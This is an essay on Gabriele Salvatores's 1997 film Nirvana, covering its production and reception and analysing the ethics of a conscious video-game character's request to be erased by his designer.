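# Nirvana (1997): Gabriele Salvatores's film about a game character who asks to be deleted

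## How Salvatores came to make a science fiction film

*Nirvana* is a 1997 Italian science fiction film directed by Gabriele Salvatores. A computer virus gives consciousness to Solo, the hero of an unreleased video game, and he asks the game's designer, Jimi Dini, to erase him. Jimi agrees, but his employer, the company Okosama Starr, keeps the master copy in its data bank. According to the synopsis in Film Movement's *Nirvana*, Jimi needs allies to get at it.

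Salvatores was an unlikely person to make a science fiction film. Born in Naples in 1950, he moved to Milan at six, founded the Teatro dell'Elfo there in 1972 and directed avant-garde plays for it until 1989. He became known for films about friends on the road: *Marrakech Express* (1989), in which a group drives to Morocco; *Turnè* (1990), about two stage actors on tour; *Mediterraneo* (1991), about Italian soldiers on a Greek island in the Second World War; and *Puerto Escondido* (1992), which he shot in Mexico. *Marrakech Express, Turnè, Mediterraneo. Analisi dei film* (Chiarello, 2022), a University of Padua thesis, reports that these four are called the "tetralogy of escape" because their characters all run from a life they can't settle in. Salvatores kept casting the same actors, especially Diego Abatantuono, Fabrizio Bentivoglio and Claudio Bisio. About twenty people made *Marrakech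 Express*, travelling by coach from Milan to the Moroccan desert and shooting the scenes in story order. The actors improvised, and the final cut of *Mediterraneo* differed greatly from its script.

The crew learned during the Mexican shoot that *Mediterraneo* had been nominated for an Academy Award. It won best foreign-language film in 1992, and Chiarello dates the end of the small productions from that moment. Salvatores next made *Sud* (1993), a political film about unemployed people in southern Italy. He then worked on an adaptation of Amitav Ghosh's novel *The Calcutta Chromosome* (1995), but nobody produced it, and he made *Nirvana* instead. Tabanelli (2015), a scholar of Italian cinema, finds clear echoes of the novel in *Nirvana* in a study of the film, *Blue-Haired-Girl Mnemonic*.

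Salvatores's remarks when *Nirvana* came out suggest that he wanted a break with his earlier work more than he wanted to make science fiction. In remarks quoted in CyberItalian's *Nirvana*, he called his movie a "turning-point film" that he had needed to make. He said his roots lay in neorealism and in *commedia all'italiana*, the Italian tradition of satirical social comedy, but he now thought that this comedy was dead and could no longer describe reality. He preferred the label "psychedelic" to "science fiction" because he had in mind a journey inside the head rather than one to unknown worlds. He had therefore kept the journey from his earlier films, and some people reproached him for it.

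### The writers he credits

He turned to cyberpunk, science fiction from the 1980s onward about hackers, powerful companies and computer networks in a run-down near future. In *Flying Saucers Would Never Land in Lucca*, a history of Italian science fiction writing, Saiber traces the word to a 1983 story by the American author Bruce Bethke and names William Gibson as the genre's best-known writer. Tabanelli considers Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) the landmark. She describes the usual characters as cyborgs, sentient programs and poor or marginal people on the edge of an enormous city. The central act is breaking into information that a company or government keeps locked away, usually done by one person alone rather than as part of a movement.

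Jimi's break-in follows that pattern closely, and Solo is a sentient program. Neither would have seemed strange to a reader of cyberpunk in 1997. Solo's request even has a precedent in *Neuromancer*, where the recorded mind of a dead hacker helps the hero with a job and asks to be erased afterward. Salvatores doesn't mention that scene in his 2023 account, so it is safer to call it a resemblance than a source.

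That account comes from Vincenzo Pisani's interview with Salvatores for the magazine Civiltà delle Macchine, twenty-six years after the film's release. Salvatores calls Philip K. Dick the forerunner of cyberpunk, lists Bruce Sterling, Gibson and Neal Stephenson after him, and says their novels were a great source of inspiration. The Torino Film Festival's programme note for *Nirvana* adds two more visual influences, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and the Italian science fiction comic *Nathan Never*. Salvatores also remembers that people still thought of the internet as open territory and called its first users cowboys, although in his view the network was already turning into a large supermarket.

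### Two sparks

Beyond his reading, Salvatores told Civiltà delle Macchine, two things set him going. He calls one playful and the other deeper.

Salvatores traces the first seed of *Nirvana* to a playful question from Abatantuono. On the sets of the earlier films, the two of them and Bentivoglio used to spend their breaks playing a football video game against each other. One evening Abatantuono asked the others what they thought the players did after the console was switched off. Did they take a shower, or go out with their girlfriends? Salvatores liked the idea of the action carrying on after the game ended, with no one at the controls.

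In Abatantuono's joke, having an inner life gives the footballers a pleasant evening off. The suffering in the film came from a second source, the suicide in 1994 of Kurt Cobain, the singer of the American rock band Nirvana. According to Salvatores, in the Italian text of the interview, Cobain left a note saying he could no longer stay "in questo gioco" ("in this game"). He says those words made him think about games and about the band's name.

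The English translation in the same issue instead reads "I don't have the passion anymore", which is how people usually quote the note. This version doesn't mention a game. The most likely explanation is that Salvatores misremembered the line and the translator went back to the original. If so, Salvatores himself added the link between Cobain's death and a video game, perhaps long afterwards. The story could still be true, since a misremembered line can inspire a film, but it is a recollection, and its neatness is a reason for caution.

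After discussing the band's name, Salvatores turns to the Buddhist idea of nirvana as release from the cycle of death and rebirth and the suffering that goes with it. He argues that Westerners tend to like reincarnation because they imagine it as a chance to live several lives. In the East, he says, people regard it as something close to a punishment, repeating the same situations and actions. He describes nirvana as the place where one no longer has to play, in the sense of having to act. Since life is complicated and often painful, he finds it reasonable to want to be free of an endless game.

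This is the closest Salvatores comes to an argument in his account of the film's origin, but suicide is different from Buddhist release. In Buddhist teaching, death alone frees nobody because another birth follows it, and the cycle ends only when craving and ignorance end. The video game fits the analogy better than Cobain's death does. Solo starts again each time he dies in the game, so his ordinary deaths correspond to rebirth, and only the deletion of the whole game corresponds to release. The analogy doesn't settle whether deletion is any kind of enlightenment or simply the end of Solo.

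At least the Buddhist part of the story has a source other than a memory from 2023. CyberItalian prints the definition of nirvana that Salvatores chose for the film. It describes a place without earth, water, fire or air, where nobody arrives, leaves, dies or is born, and calls this place the end of pain. The passage closely matches one in the *Udana*, an early Buddhist collection of sayings, though CyberItalian refers to Zen. Salvatores had therefore tied the title to the end of suffering by the time the film opened. He had no theory of how a program might come to suffer, and nothing in his account of the film's origin suggests that he looked for one.

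### What audiences knew in 1997

The film opened in Italian cinemas on 24 January 1997. Salvatores told Civiltà delle Macchine that the general public then knew little about virtual reality, the internet or digital technology of any kind. He says that some viewers who heard about computer viruses in the film left the cinema afraid they had caught something.

He gives no name, place or number to support the anecdote, but wider unease about digital technology is easier to confirm. In September 1996 the Venice film festival put on an exhibition about it, and the reports in l'Unità's *L'onda nuova è digitale* (1996) had to explain from scratch how an actor could perform in an empty blue room while a computer drew the scenery around him. The visitors were mostly film professionals, but even among them the newspaper found ignorance of the technology, fear of failing to master it and worry about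 the cost. This makes it plausible that a few ticket-buyers were frightened too.

The film's only explanation for Solo's consciousness is a computer virus. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, which doesn't explain how a game character could have experiences. But viewers who loosely thought of a virus as a germ that enters a body and changes it were unlikely to ask how it made Solo conscious, so Salvatores could assume that he was and focus on what he wanted.

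The same pages of l'Unità describe an interactive CD-ROM companion to the film, called "Nirvana X-ROM". It was to open with a message that the story had not finished after all and that the user was now Jimi, free to explore the film's spaces and reach many different endings. Continuing the story this way is at odds with Solo's request to be deleted. It also contrasts with Salvatores's comments in 2023, when he called cinema an authoritarian medium, in which the director decides what the audience sees, and doubted that he would want to build a game.

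### Science fiction in Italy

Before *Nirvana*, Italian directors had made few science fiction films that anyone took seriously. The usual exception is Elio Petri's *The 10th Victim* (1965), which Pisani names in his introduction to the interview, though he adds that Petri used the future mainly to criticise the Italy of the post-war boom. CyberItalian adds Ugo Gregoretti's *Omicron* (1963) and the comedy *Totò nella luna* (1958), dismisses the rest as B movies and calls *Nirvana* the first real Italian science fiction film. That is too generous to *Nirvana*, because Mario Bava's *Terrore nello spazio* (1965) helped to inspire Ridley Scott's *Alien*, as Saiber notes, and Tabanelli lists two low-budget Italian films from 1989 with cyberpunk elements.

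Baccolini, in *The Uncomfortable Relationship Between Science Fiction and Italy*, sorts the Italian films by their audience. Films for the home market were often comedies and satires. Those that producers also hoped to sell abroad were more serious adventures, and their directors used American names. Antonio Margheriti became Anthony Dawson, and Alfonso Brescia became Al Bradley. Both groups of films had low budgets. Margheriti thought the genre probably did not suit "the Italian mentality".

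Carlo Fruttero, who edited Urania, the main Italian series of science fiction books, gave a more specific explanation. He is supposed to have said that nobody could imagine a flying saucer landing in Lucca, a small Tuscan city. Saiber quotes a 1968 television clip in which he tries the idea with a Lombard town. Fishermen see the saucer and tell the local police chief, who calls the mayor, who drives off in his little Fiat to inform the prefect, and by then the story has turned into a sketch of provincial life. Saiber shows that Italian novelists proved Fruttero wrong many times, but his point holds up better for Italian films. Salvatores, who had started in comedy and grown tired of it, avoided the problem by setting his story in the Northern Agglomerate, a vast city in no particular country.

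### A city in a car factory

Salvatores wrote the script with Gloria Corica and Pino Cacucci, whose novel had been the basis of *Puerto Escondido*. Unifrance, which promotes French cinema abroad, lists two Italian production companies for the film, Colorado Film and Tiger Cinematografica, and a French one, Davis Films, with Samuel Hadida as co-producer.

The filmmakers built the Agglomerate in a disused Alfa Romeo car plant at Portello, in the north-west of Milan. According to CyberItalian, the production took over 140,000 square metres. Matteucci (1996) reported that April, in *Portello Nord e Sud si riaprono i giochi*, that the owner was putting the land up for sale after the great bribery scandal of the early 1990s ended plans for two skyscrapers, a hotel and a headquarters for the chemical company Bayer, which the city council had approved in 1987. The production designers, Giancarlo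 Basili and Sonia Peng, laid out a rich, guarded centre and a ring of poor, crowded districts with names such as Marrakech and Bombay City, all under constant snowfall.

Moria's review, *Nirvana (1997)*, credits the firm Digitalia Graphics with the computer images and Sergio Stivaletti, a veteran of Italian horror films, with the mechanical effects. Cost-cutting is visible in places. For example, the crew shot the climax, in which Jimi enters the company's data bank, in a shabby corridor. Moria describes the budget as low, while Cinemaitaliano.info's *Nirvana*, a notice about the film's restoration, ranks the film among the most important and spectacular Italian science fiction productions of recent decades. Both descriptions can be right, since the first compares the film with Hollywood productions and the second with films like Margheriti's.

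Salvatores cast Christopher Lambert as Jimi. Lambert had been an international star since *Greystoke* (1984) and *Highlander* (1986), but had spent much of the 1990s in low-budget action films. The French actress Emmanuelle Seigner plays Lisa, the girlfriend who has left Jimi, and Sergio Rubini and Stefania Rocca play Joystick and Naima, the hackers who help him. Salvatores also gave small parts to Bisio, Gigio Alberti and Silvio Orlando from his old company. Chiarello thinks that the closeness of the early films inevitably faded as the productions grew. A set of this size could not be run as informally, but the group had not dissolved. When the film went to the Cannes festival in May 1997, l'Unità (1997) reported that the whole "Salvatores clan" was there, along with a cheerful Lambert, who was certain that he had made his best film since *Greystoke*.

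Salvatores cast Abatantuono, who had asked the question about the footballers, as Solo. He filmed him in live action on built sets, including for the scenes inside the game. Italian audiences had known Abatantuono's face and voice for years, mostly from comedies, and already liked him when they saw him play a simulated mind.

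## What Solo goes through, and why he asks to be deleted

Solo dies several times before the audience finds out what he is. In the opening, which Moria praises, someone shoots him, the scene starts over, and he dies again. Salvatores then gradually reveals that he is the hero of a video game and can see and talk to its designer. This order helps Solo's case a good deal, because viewers who have just watched a man die repeatedly are unlikely to question whether he can mind it.

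The game is a manhunt that ends with the hunted man's death, and Okosama Starr plans to release it at Christmas, three days away. When the virus strikes, Solo acquires what the film calls "a kind of consciousness", a phrase Orsitto quotes in the scholarly essay *Nirvana di Gabriele Salvatores*. At first he doesn't know that he is a computer image, according to Brennan's AllMovie synopsis, *Nirvana (1997)*.

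Most accounts treat the virus as the cause of Solo's change. The 2004 review in The American, a magazine published in Rome, describes the virus as "humanizing" him, and the Unifrance synopsis mentions only a bug that leads him to realise he is fictional. Moria first says the virus made him aware, but later says he "is really a virus". That would make him an intruder with the character's face, rather than the character Jimi wrote, now aware. The first version fits the film better, because Solo treats the character's deaths as his own.

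Once Solo can talk to Jimi, he asks about his existence. Film Connoisseur (2014), a blog, compares this to a person questioning God if God were available. But Jimi lacks a god's power, since he invented the manhunt but doesn't own it and can't stop its release. In a speech that Orsitto quotes, Solo tells Jimi to look around and asks what would follow if nothing Jimi saw existed and Jimi were like him. The speech invites Jimi to imagine being in Solo's place, though it doesn't prove that Solo suffers. It works because Lisa has left Jimi and he is already unhappy with his life.

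According to the *Nirvana* entry in Theme Ontology, an online catalogue of themes in fiction, Solo wants to die shortly after he becomes sentient. In Brennan's version, he pleads with Jimi to destroy every copy of the game so that he won't have to relive the same events forever. Film Movement has him ask Jimi "to free him, to erase him", as though these were one act, and Solo seems to see it that way too. Orsitto quotes him as telling Jimi that the only thing anyone can do in there is stop playing, and that whoever manages it is free. Orsitto also hears an echo of Luigi Pirandello's play *Six Characters in Search of an Author* (1921). Unlike Solo, who wants his story stopped, Pirandello's characters beg for someone to stage theirs.

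Jimi then goes to find help, and Solo has to carry on in the game while he waits. They keep talking through screens that Jimi comes across on his way, as the blog 100 Films (2011) notes. Solo also tries to wake the other characters. He tries to pull Maria, a prostitute in the game played by Amanda Sandrelli, out of her virtual existence. He confronts a street gang and argues that they are virtual characters who don't have to behave as their program dictates, but they continue to follow the program. Solo's name means "alone" in Italian, which Orsitto takes as a hint at his loneliness as the only one who has glimpsed the truth.

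### The argument

Solo never sets out his reasons in order, but the scenes supply them:

1. He feels what happens to the character he is, including each death.
2. He remembers earlier rounds of the game.
3. The rounds have no end.
4. He can neither leave the game nor end it from inside.
5. Jimi can end it.

Therefore, he concludes, Jimi should.

The opening supports the first premise, and also the second once it becomes clear that Solo knows he has been there before. The scenes with Maria and the gang support the fourth. Solo might change his world from within if he could talk the other characters out of the plot, but he can't, and dying doesn't get him out either. The conversations with Jimi support the fifth, though Jimi must also get at the master copy.

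The third premise is weaker than it sounds, because nobody plays a game for eternity and most people give up on one within weeks. The number of copies is a better reason for alarm, and Cyberpunk Review's *Nirvana* (2006), a review on a fan site, mentions that Solo doesn't want anyone to duplicate him. Suppose Okosama Starr sells 100,000 copies, each buyer plays for twenty hours and Solo dies every ten minutes. He would die twelve million times. These figures are invented, but even much smaller ones would be alarming.

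The copies also change whom the request is for. A Solo on a buyer's machine might remember everything up to the moment of copying, but he would then live his own life, and the Solo who talks to Jimi would feel none of it. Erasing the Solo on Jimi's machine ends an existing mind, while erasing the master copy mostly prevents new ones. Solo asks for both together, and Salvatores assumes that the master copy contains the conscious Solo, not the character as he was before the virus.

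Even with all five premises in place, the conclusion needs one more, that nothing short of deletion would do. Solo doesn't argue for that.

### What memory adds

A second game hero could be just like Solo except that he forgets everything at each restart. If a gunman behind a certain door shoots him in each of a hundred rounds, and each shot hurts for ten seconds before the game restarts, he goes through a thousand seconds of pain, or about seventeen minutes. But he never knows about more than ten seconds of it at a time, so he walks up to the door as calmly the hundredth time as he did the first.

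Solo's first round is the same, but in the second he knows about the door. Cyberpunk Review explains that in each round he has to work out how to avoid getting killed so that he can get further into the plot. Memory therefore helps him at first, since he can take another route and avoid being shot. But the other route leads to the next gunman, and now he is afraid on the way. If a round lasts ten minutes and he spends half of it in fear, a hundred rounds contain more than eight hours of fear and at most seventeen minutes of pain. CyberItalian's summary also emphasises his fear. In it, Solo realises that he will always be afraid and that whatever he does in the game will be useless.

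Cyberpunk Review likens his situation to *Groundhog Day* (1993), in which a television weatherman relives a single day. His memory saves him. He learns the piano, gets to know the townspeople and finally wakes up the next morning. The townspeople forget him every night, but they respond to what he does during the day. Solo's companions, however, stick to their program, and getting better at the game only moves him further through a story that someone else wrote.

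Philosophers who follow John Locke think that memory makes someone the same person over time. On that view, the forgetful hero doesn't survive a restart, and his hundred rounds are a hundred short lives. Solo survives every shot because he remembers, so his experience is closer to torture than to death, and deletion would be his first real death. But memory can't explain all of the harm, because if a shot hurts, it hurts the forgetful hero just as much, even though he forgets the pain and so can't complain about it.

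### Does he feel it?

Jimi can't be sure that anything hurts Solo. He wrote Solo as the hero of a manhunt, so he designed him to look frightened and try not to get shot. Behaviour that no designer would have planned is better evidence. Solo talks to the man outside the game, lectures a street gang about its programming and asks for the game he stars in to be destroyed. A virus could make a program do strange things, but these actions are consistent with each other and follow from a correct understanding of where Solo is. They are good evidence that he understands his situation, but weaker evidence that he suffers in it, because a program might work out that it was a game character and feel nothing.

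Unlike Jimi, the audience gets Abatantuono's face and voice and an opening told from Solo's side. Viewers accept an actor's fear as the character's, so they believe that Solo feels without being given a reason. This seems fair enough in fiction, where Salvatores can suppose that Solo feels and go on to ask what Jimi should do about it, but it makes the first premise an assumption.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that nobody should put themselves in Jimi's position. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he argues for a global moratorium, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial conscious experience or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that to suffer, a being must be conscious, have a model of itself as a self, have states that feel bad to it, and be unable to step back from those states by recognising them as mere representations. Solo is an interesting case for the last condition,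 because he knows the whole game is unreal, including the bullets, and still fears them. Metzinger also worries that copying could multiply artificial suffering enormously, which is Solo's worry about Christmas. A moratorium would cover the copies, which nobody has made yet, but it would do nothing for the Solo who already exists. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), by Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas, is more permissive. It would allow organisations to develop conscious systems if doing so contributed significantly to understanding such systems and preventing their suffering, and if effective safeguards kept the risk of suffering low. Under this approach, someone might learn how to tell whether a mind like Solo's feels anything. However, it depends on voluntary commitments, and Okosama Starr seems unlikely to make one three days before a Christmas release.

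### The characters who don't know

Deleting the game would also erase Maria, the gang and everybody else in it, and none of them asked for that. The film offers some support for the idea that they are only scenery, since the virus seems to have changed nobody but Solo. The others also carry on with their program after he tells them they are in a video game, but this is weak evidence, because most people would do the same if a stranger told them that.

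Solo's history is another reason for doubt. In Brennan's synopsis, he is conscious before he knows what he is. Then, he must have looked much as Maria does now, busy inside the game and with nothing to say to its designer. So Maria's not knowing about the game doesn't prove that she feels nothing. She could be like the forgetful hero, who feels every shot but doesn't remember any of them.

Jimi hears only from Solo, so nobody speaks up for Maria, and nobody asks her whether she wants to be deleted. Solo tries to help her, but if he succeeded, he would give her the knowledge that he can't bear himself. The best defence of deletion is that the other characters lose nothing if they feel nothing, and that if they do feel, it frees them from something they could never have refused. The second part is doubtful, because without Solo's memories Maria might find a good part of each round tolerable,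 like the footballers in Abatantuono's joke.

### A wish made under fire

Countries that allow doctors to help patients die have had to decide when to accept a request. Dutch law, in force since 2002, requires, among other things, a voluntary and well-considered request, unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, no reasonable alternative, and the opinion of a second, independent doctor. The list is a useful check on Solo's request, even though he isn't a patient and Jimi isn't a doctor.

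Solo meets part of it. He understands his situation, nobody is pressing him, and he has three days to withdraw his request. Those days may feel long to him, since three days of continuous play at ten minutes a round would come to 432 rounds. But he decides very soon after waking up, and his efforts with Maria and the gang suggest he still wants things besides deletion.

No one gives a second opinion, and Jimi is poorly placed to decide without one. Film Movement describes both Jimi and Solo as wounded souls and calls Solo Jimi's true alter ego. Orsitto finds that everything Jimi does after accepting Solo's view of freedom is self-destructive. Jimi may therefore agree to the request because he recognises himself in it.

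People usually discount a wish to die formed in agony because the agony may pass and the person may later be glad to be alive. That reason is weaker in Solo's case, even if he would say anything to make the shooting stop, because he can't expect his agony to pass as long as the game stays as it is. Whether his wish should count therefore depends on whether somebody could change the game or get him out of it.

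### Other ways out

Viewers have different ideas about what is wrong for Solo, and what would have helped him depends on which is right. Paul F (2005), an amateur reviewer, remembers Solo begging for a way out, or at least to stop feeling the pain of being killed. If he remembers correctly, Solo did not ask only for deletion. Studentessa Matta, a site for people learning Italian, describes Solo as bored with his existence. Jimi could presumably make the game less painful or less dull more easily than he could rob a data bank. But he would have to do it before Christmas and get the change past his employer, who wants to sell a game about a manhunt.

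The critic Luca Malavasi, whom Orsitto quotes, thinks Solo's trouble is that he has noticed his world has an edge, with possibilities beyond it, and can't change into something that could reach them. Malavasi doesn't blame the video game itself or Solo's repeated deaths and returns, so he doesn't think a better game would be enough. Orsitto adds that death is the one change still open to Solo. This reading explains the scenes with Maria and the gang well, because Solo is trying to change something in them. It explains his request to be deleted less well. Plenty of people can see lives they will never be able to lead, and few would accept that as grounds for being erased. Solo's wish looks reasonable because of the endless killing, which Malavasi sets aside.

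Freedom would address Solo's complaint directly, and there are precedents for it in film. Orsitto lists Woody Allen's *The Purple Rose of Cairo* (1985), in which a character walks off a cinema screen and into the life of a woman in the audience. Technology in Jimi's world also suggests a way to do it. Moria describes how Jimi puts a chip with Lisa's recorded memories into Naima's head and is able to talk to Lisa again. Nobody proposes anything similar for Solo, though visiting someone else's body wouldn't give him a life of his own, and Naima might not have agreed to it.

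That leaves the loss of awareness. In Moria's plot summary, Jimi looks for Joystick so he can find and eliminate the virus, which would cure the game instead of destroying it. The company would have its product and Jimi would be out of danger. For Solo, the cure would probably amount to deletion, since the mind that asked for it would be gone, but a figure with his face would still be running from gunmen. That would do no harm if the unaware characters feel nothing, but if they do feel, the cure would leave all the pain in place and remove the only character able to object to it. Jimi can't find out which is true. Erasing the whole game is his only option that leaves nobody in pain either way, which is a stronger argument for it than any Solo gives him. The erasure works only if Jimi reaches the master copy, because otherwise anyone who buys a copy can start the manhunt again.

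## How Jimi carries out the request, and what the ending does to it

Jimi can erase the game from his own computer at any time, but Okosama Starr owns the finished software, as 100 Films points out. Jimi therefore has to break into the company's data bank before Christmas, because nobody could collect every copy once thousands of customers had the game.

The film ends before anyone buys the game, so we can only infer what its release would do to Solo. If every copy contained the Solo who became conscious on Jimi's computer, each one could ask only its own customer for help. Tabanelli describes an advertisement in the film that promises a game that plays directly into the player's mind. A customer who heard Solo beg for deletion would probably think it was part of the story. But if the conscious Solo never reached the master copy, erasing Jimi's copy would be enough to grant his request, and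 the break-in would protect only characters who had never asked to be deleted.

### From Marrakech to Bombay City

The film opens on Lisa's face in a video message she recorded for Jimi before she left, almost a year earlier. She complains that he seems to have trapped her in one of his worlds. Solo later makes nearly the same complaint, but Lisa, unlike him, was able to leave. Most of the film is a flashback to the previous two days, which Jimi recalls while sitting in room 717 of the Chelsea Hotel, wearing a virtual reality helmet. Bored with a comfortable life that he spends mostly alone, he leaves the city's guarded centre to find hackers who can get him into the data bank and to learn what happened to Lisa.

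In the Marrakech district, Jimi meets Joystick, an old friend of Lisa's. Joystick used to be an angel, a hacker who could enter company data banks unseen, but he quit after watching a network "fry" his best friend. He has since sold his corneas and sees in black and white through two worn-out cameras. He suggests recruiting Naima, who reads digital data through a socket in her forehead. She erased most of her memory to make room for the computer behind the socket, and she can't remember anything from more than a year ago.

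Solo's suffering seems to matter mainly to Jimi. Jimi wins over Joystick, who wants colour cameras, by telling him that the break-in will also give them access to the company's money, which Cyberpunk Review describes as millions in illegal funds. Naima believes in karma yoga, which she explains as doing everything as well as one can even if it seems impossible. She later proposes giving the leftover money to the people of the city.

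Okosama Starr sends yakuza, Japanese gangsters, after them. Moria and Cyberpunk Review both report that the pursuers want the game, so Jimi presumably has a later version than the one in the data bank. Organ dealers chase him through the alleys of Bombay City, and Film Connoisseur praises an escape through a hotel where every room contains a new absurdity. Tabanelli compares the districts to the levels of a video game because Jimi, like Solo, has to work out how to survive each one to reach the next, although Jimi seems to have only one attempt.

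In a comic scene on the way, Jimi and Joystick try to pay for fuel with a fake credit chip, and the automatic pump laughs at them and announces that it has filled their tank with sulphuric acid. Nobody wonders whether the pump is conscious, so lifelike behaviour apparently isn't enough to move Jimi. Solo differs from the pump because he wants something for himself.

### Lisa on a chip

In Bombay City the three find a virus strong enough for the break-in. Jimi also learns that Lisa died a few months earlier. The chip with her memories comes from a spiritual leader there. In Moria's account, Jimi uses it to talk to Lisa and to make love to her again.

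Lisa is the film's second case of a mind held in a machine, but nothing happens to her until someone plays the chip, whereas Solo suffers whenever the game runs. When Naima plays it, her own brain processes Lisa's memories, which makes it hard to say who is speaking. The next morning she tells Jimi that he slept with her, not Lisa, and calls the memories just data. This is a problem for Locke's view of memory, because Naima has far more of Lisa's past in her head than of her own, yet still knows that she is Naima.

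Through Naima, Lisa contributes only her view of the past. Solo argues with people, makes plans and has a definite wish about his future, so he has a much stronger claim to be a person.

Jimi also treats Solo and Lisa differently. He risks his life to respect Solo's wish, but he uses Lisa's memories for one more night with her, even though she had left him and can't refuse. Moria says that Lisa left the recording herself, which suggests that she wanted someone to hear it, but that is little evidence of what else she would have agreed to.

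### The break-in

Naima first sends in the virus, which keeps changing form to confuse the company's system. Jimi then enters the data bank with his mind, which the hackers call flying. The network responds with "devils", figures it builds from the intruder's own memories. Jimi meets his father and Lisa. The devils give him a reason to stay, and while he circles through his memories, the network burns his brain.

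The network's version of Lisa nearly stops Jimi. She is drawn from his own memory, so she can tell him only what he already believes or fears. Naima notices that he is lingering and uses the chip to tell him what Lisa really thought, which doesn't match what this version says. Without the chip's evidence from outside his own head, Jimi couldn't compare this Lisa with the real one.

To get past the devils altogether, Jimi has to stop thinking about his past and future, ignore his body and focus only on the target, much as a meditator focuses on the breath. He then becomes an angel, and the network can't detect him. This makes sense within the story, because a defence that exploits attachments can't work on someone who has let go of them. By the same logic, Naima should be the ideal intruder, since she has only a year of her own memories for the network to use, but she has to be at the keyboard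 to steer the virus.

The hackers take their money, and Joystick and Naima leave the hotel room before Jimi has finished so that nobody catches them there. At the heart of the system he finds a school blackboard with "Nirvana" written on it in white chalk. He wipes the word off, which in room 717 is a single mouse click, and this erases the game and Solo.

### Release or death

By the end of the break-in, Jimi is at peace. He has accepted that Lisa left him and understands why. This is fairly close to what Buddhists mean by nirvana, which a person can reach while still alive. According to tradition, the Buddha reached it at thirty-five and went on teaching for forty-five years. The end of his craving freed him from rebirth.

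Solo escapes rebirth without the inner change that is supposed to make this possible. The Buddha's first sermon lists the craving for non-existence among the cravings that keep people in the cycle of rebirth, and Solo craves non-existence more than anyone else in the film. But only the game restarts him, so erasing it ends his rebirths, which death can't do for a human being.

The film repeats a line, which Orsitto quotes, about being like a snowflake that falls nowhere. CyberItalian connects it with Zen and with the snow that falls on the city throughout the film. The line probably comes from a story in the *Blue Cliff Record*, a twelfth-century Chinese Zen collection, in which a layman named Pang admires the snow and remarks that the flakes fall nowhere else, meaning that each lands exactly where it does. The film's version leaves out "else" and so describes a snowflake that never lands,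 which fits the character's deletion better than the Zen idea.

Buddhism also offers a way to ease Solo's suffering without deleting him. A well-known early discourse compares pain to an arrow, and distress about the pain to a second arrow that a trained person can avoid. If Solo spends far more time in fear than in pain, the second arrow accounts for most of his suffering. In theory, he could avoid it by doing what Jimi does in the data bank. But nobody teaches him how, and it would be strange to recommend this while the gunmen were still shooting and somebody could stop them.

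Deletion is therefore death, but it does end a cycle. That is enough for Solo, who wanted the killing to stop and never claimed to be seeking wisdom. The Buddhist language mostly helps the audience, by making his death sound like an achievement.

### "Naima is on line"

The yakuza are about to enter room 717 when Jimi makes the final click. He is holding a gun, and when he fires it the film runs quickly backwards through earlier scenes, intercut with close-ups of Naima's blue hair and eyes. The message "Naima is on line" then appears. Some plot summaries place it in the closing credits and conclude that the whole story was a game inside another game. Tabanelli, who worked from the Italian DVD, places it on a computer monitor in the last frame. She also thinks the story could have been a game, with Naima as the player.

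There is some evidence for a second game. When Solo tells Maria that they are in a game, she asks why the people outside couldn't be in one too. The rewind also looks like a restart after a player's death. But the message proves little, because the same words appear earlier on the screen in Naima's truck, after she has been hacking into the television news. They may mean only that she got away and is back at her computer. Tabanelli also quotes critics who read the ending differently. Marco Lombardi wondered whether Jimi was rewinding his own memories, and Emily Auger suggested, among other things, that his marijuana was stronger than he thought. In CyberItalian's summary, Jimi erases himself along with the game. Salvatores clearly invites the idea of a second game, but he doesn't confirm it.

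If the idea is right, the rewind probably undoes the deletion, because it takes the story back to when Solo was still alive. He would have to wake up, suffer and ask again to be deleted whenever Naima played. Jimi would also be a character in one game helping a character in another, rather than a real man taking pity on a simulated one.

Viewers could draw opposite conclusions from that. They have taken Jimi's grief seriously for almost two hours without asking what he is made of, so they might decide that Solo's fear deserved the same treatment, or that neither of them ever felt anything. The ending adds no evidence about whether a simulated mind can feel. But even if Jimi is simulated, hardly anyone would think Naima should erase him for his own good, since he has just made peace with his life. Solo's life must therefore be unbearable because of the manhunt, not because he is simulated.

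### What Jimi owed Solo

Jimi never meant to create a person. He wrote Solo as a game character and a virus made Solo conscious, so Jimi is not responsible for him in the way that a parent is for a child. But Jimi designed the manhunt, made his living from such games, and is the person Solo can ask for help, which is enough to oblige him to do something. He compares well with the maker in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), who promises his creature a companion and then destroys her before she is finished. Jimi keeps his promise and may die as a result.

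Okosama Starr's ownership is a weak objection to the deletion. Many countries limit what owners may do to animals because animals can suffer, and a similar limit could apply to a program that suffers. Jimi's motives are a more serious worry. Tabanelli, drawing on the film scholar William Hope, thinks Jimi is pursuing artistic freedom by keeping his creation from becoming a commodity. An author might burn a manuscript for that reason. But if this were Jimi's main reason, he would have just as much reason to delete Solo if Solo wanted to live.

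Solo's consent makes the deletion something Jimi does for him, but it doesn't cover Maria or the other characters, or show that deletion was the best plan available. Naima can break into the television news, for instance, so the three could have told the city that the hero of the Christmas game was conscious. They don't try this, though Okosama Starr would have denied it and most viewers might have laughed. Instead, Jimi destroys the best evidence that a game character can become conscious, and the company can hire another designer and start another manhunt.

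As Lisa's chip suggests, Jimi could also have stored a copy of Solo, erased everything else and left the copy switched off until somebody could build it a better world. This would have saved Solo's memories, the main thing he loses, and left room for a change of mind. But Solo asked for a permanent end, and anyone who found the copy could put it back into the manhunt.

The film's companion CD-ROM deals with roughly that danger. Its writer, Bruno Tognolini, told the website Genesis Temple that he started from the idea that uninstalling a program always leaves traces on the computer. According to the *Nirvana X-ROM* entry on MobyGames, an online video game database, Jimi has wiped the source code, but parts of the game survive in his archives and someone might reassemble them. The player has to search Jimi's house for the remaining code and destroy it. Some of Solo has evidently survived the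 deletion, since at one point he asks the player for a password, a sentence from Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio*. Abatantuono came back to play him and improvised most of his lines.

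## How the film was received, from 1997 to 2026

*Nirvana* did well in Italy. It opened on 112 screens in January 1997 and took about $1.7 million in its first weekend, nearly $15,000 a screen. The only film that did better was Leonardo Pieraccioni's *The Cyclone*, a comedy, though Salvatores had just pronounced Italian comedy dead.

*Nirvana* went on to earn $10 million, about six times its opening weekend. Films that sell only on famous names tend to fade faster, so people were probably recommending it to each other. David Rooney reviewed it in the trade paper *Variety* a week after the opening. He was impressed by how it looked but thought its badly structured story weakened it, and many later critics have agreed on both points.

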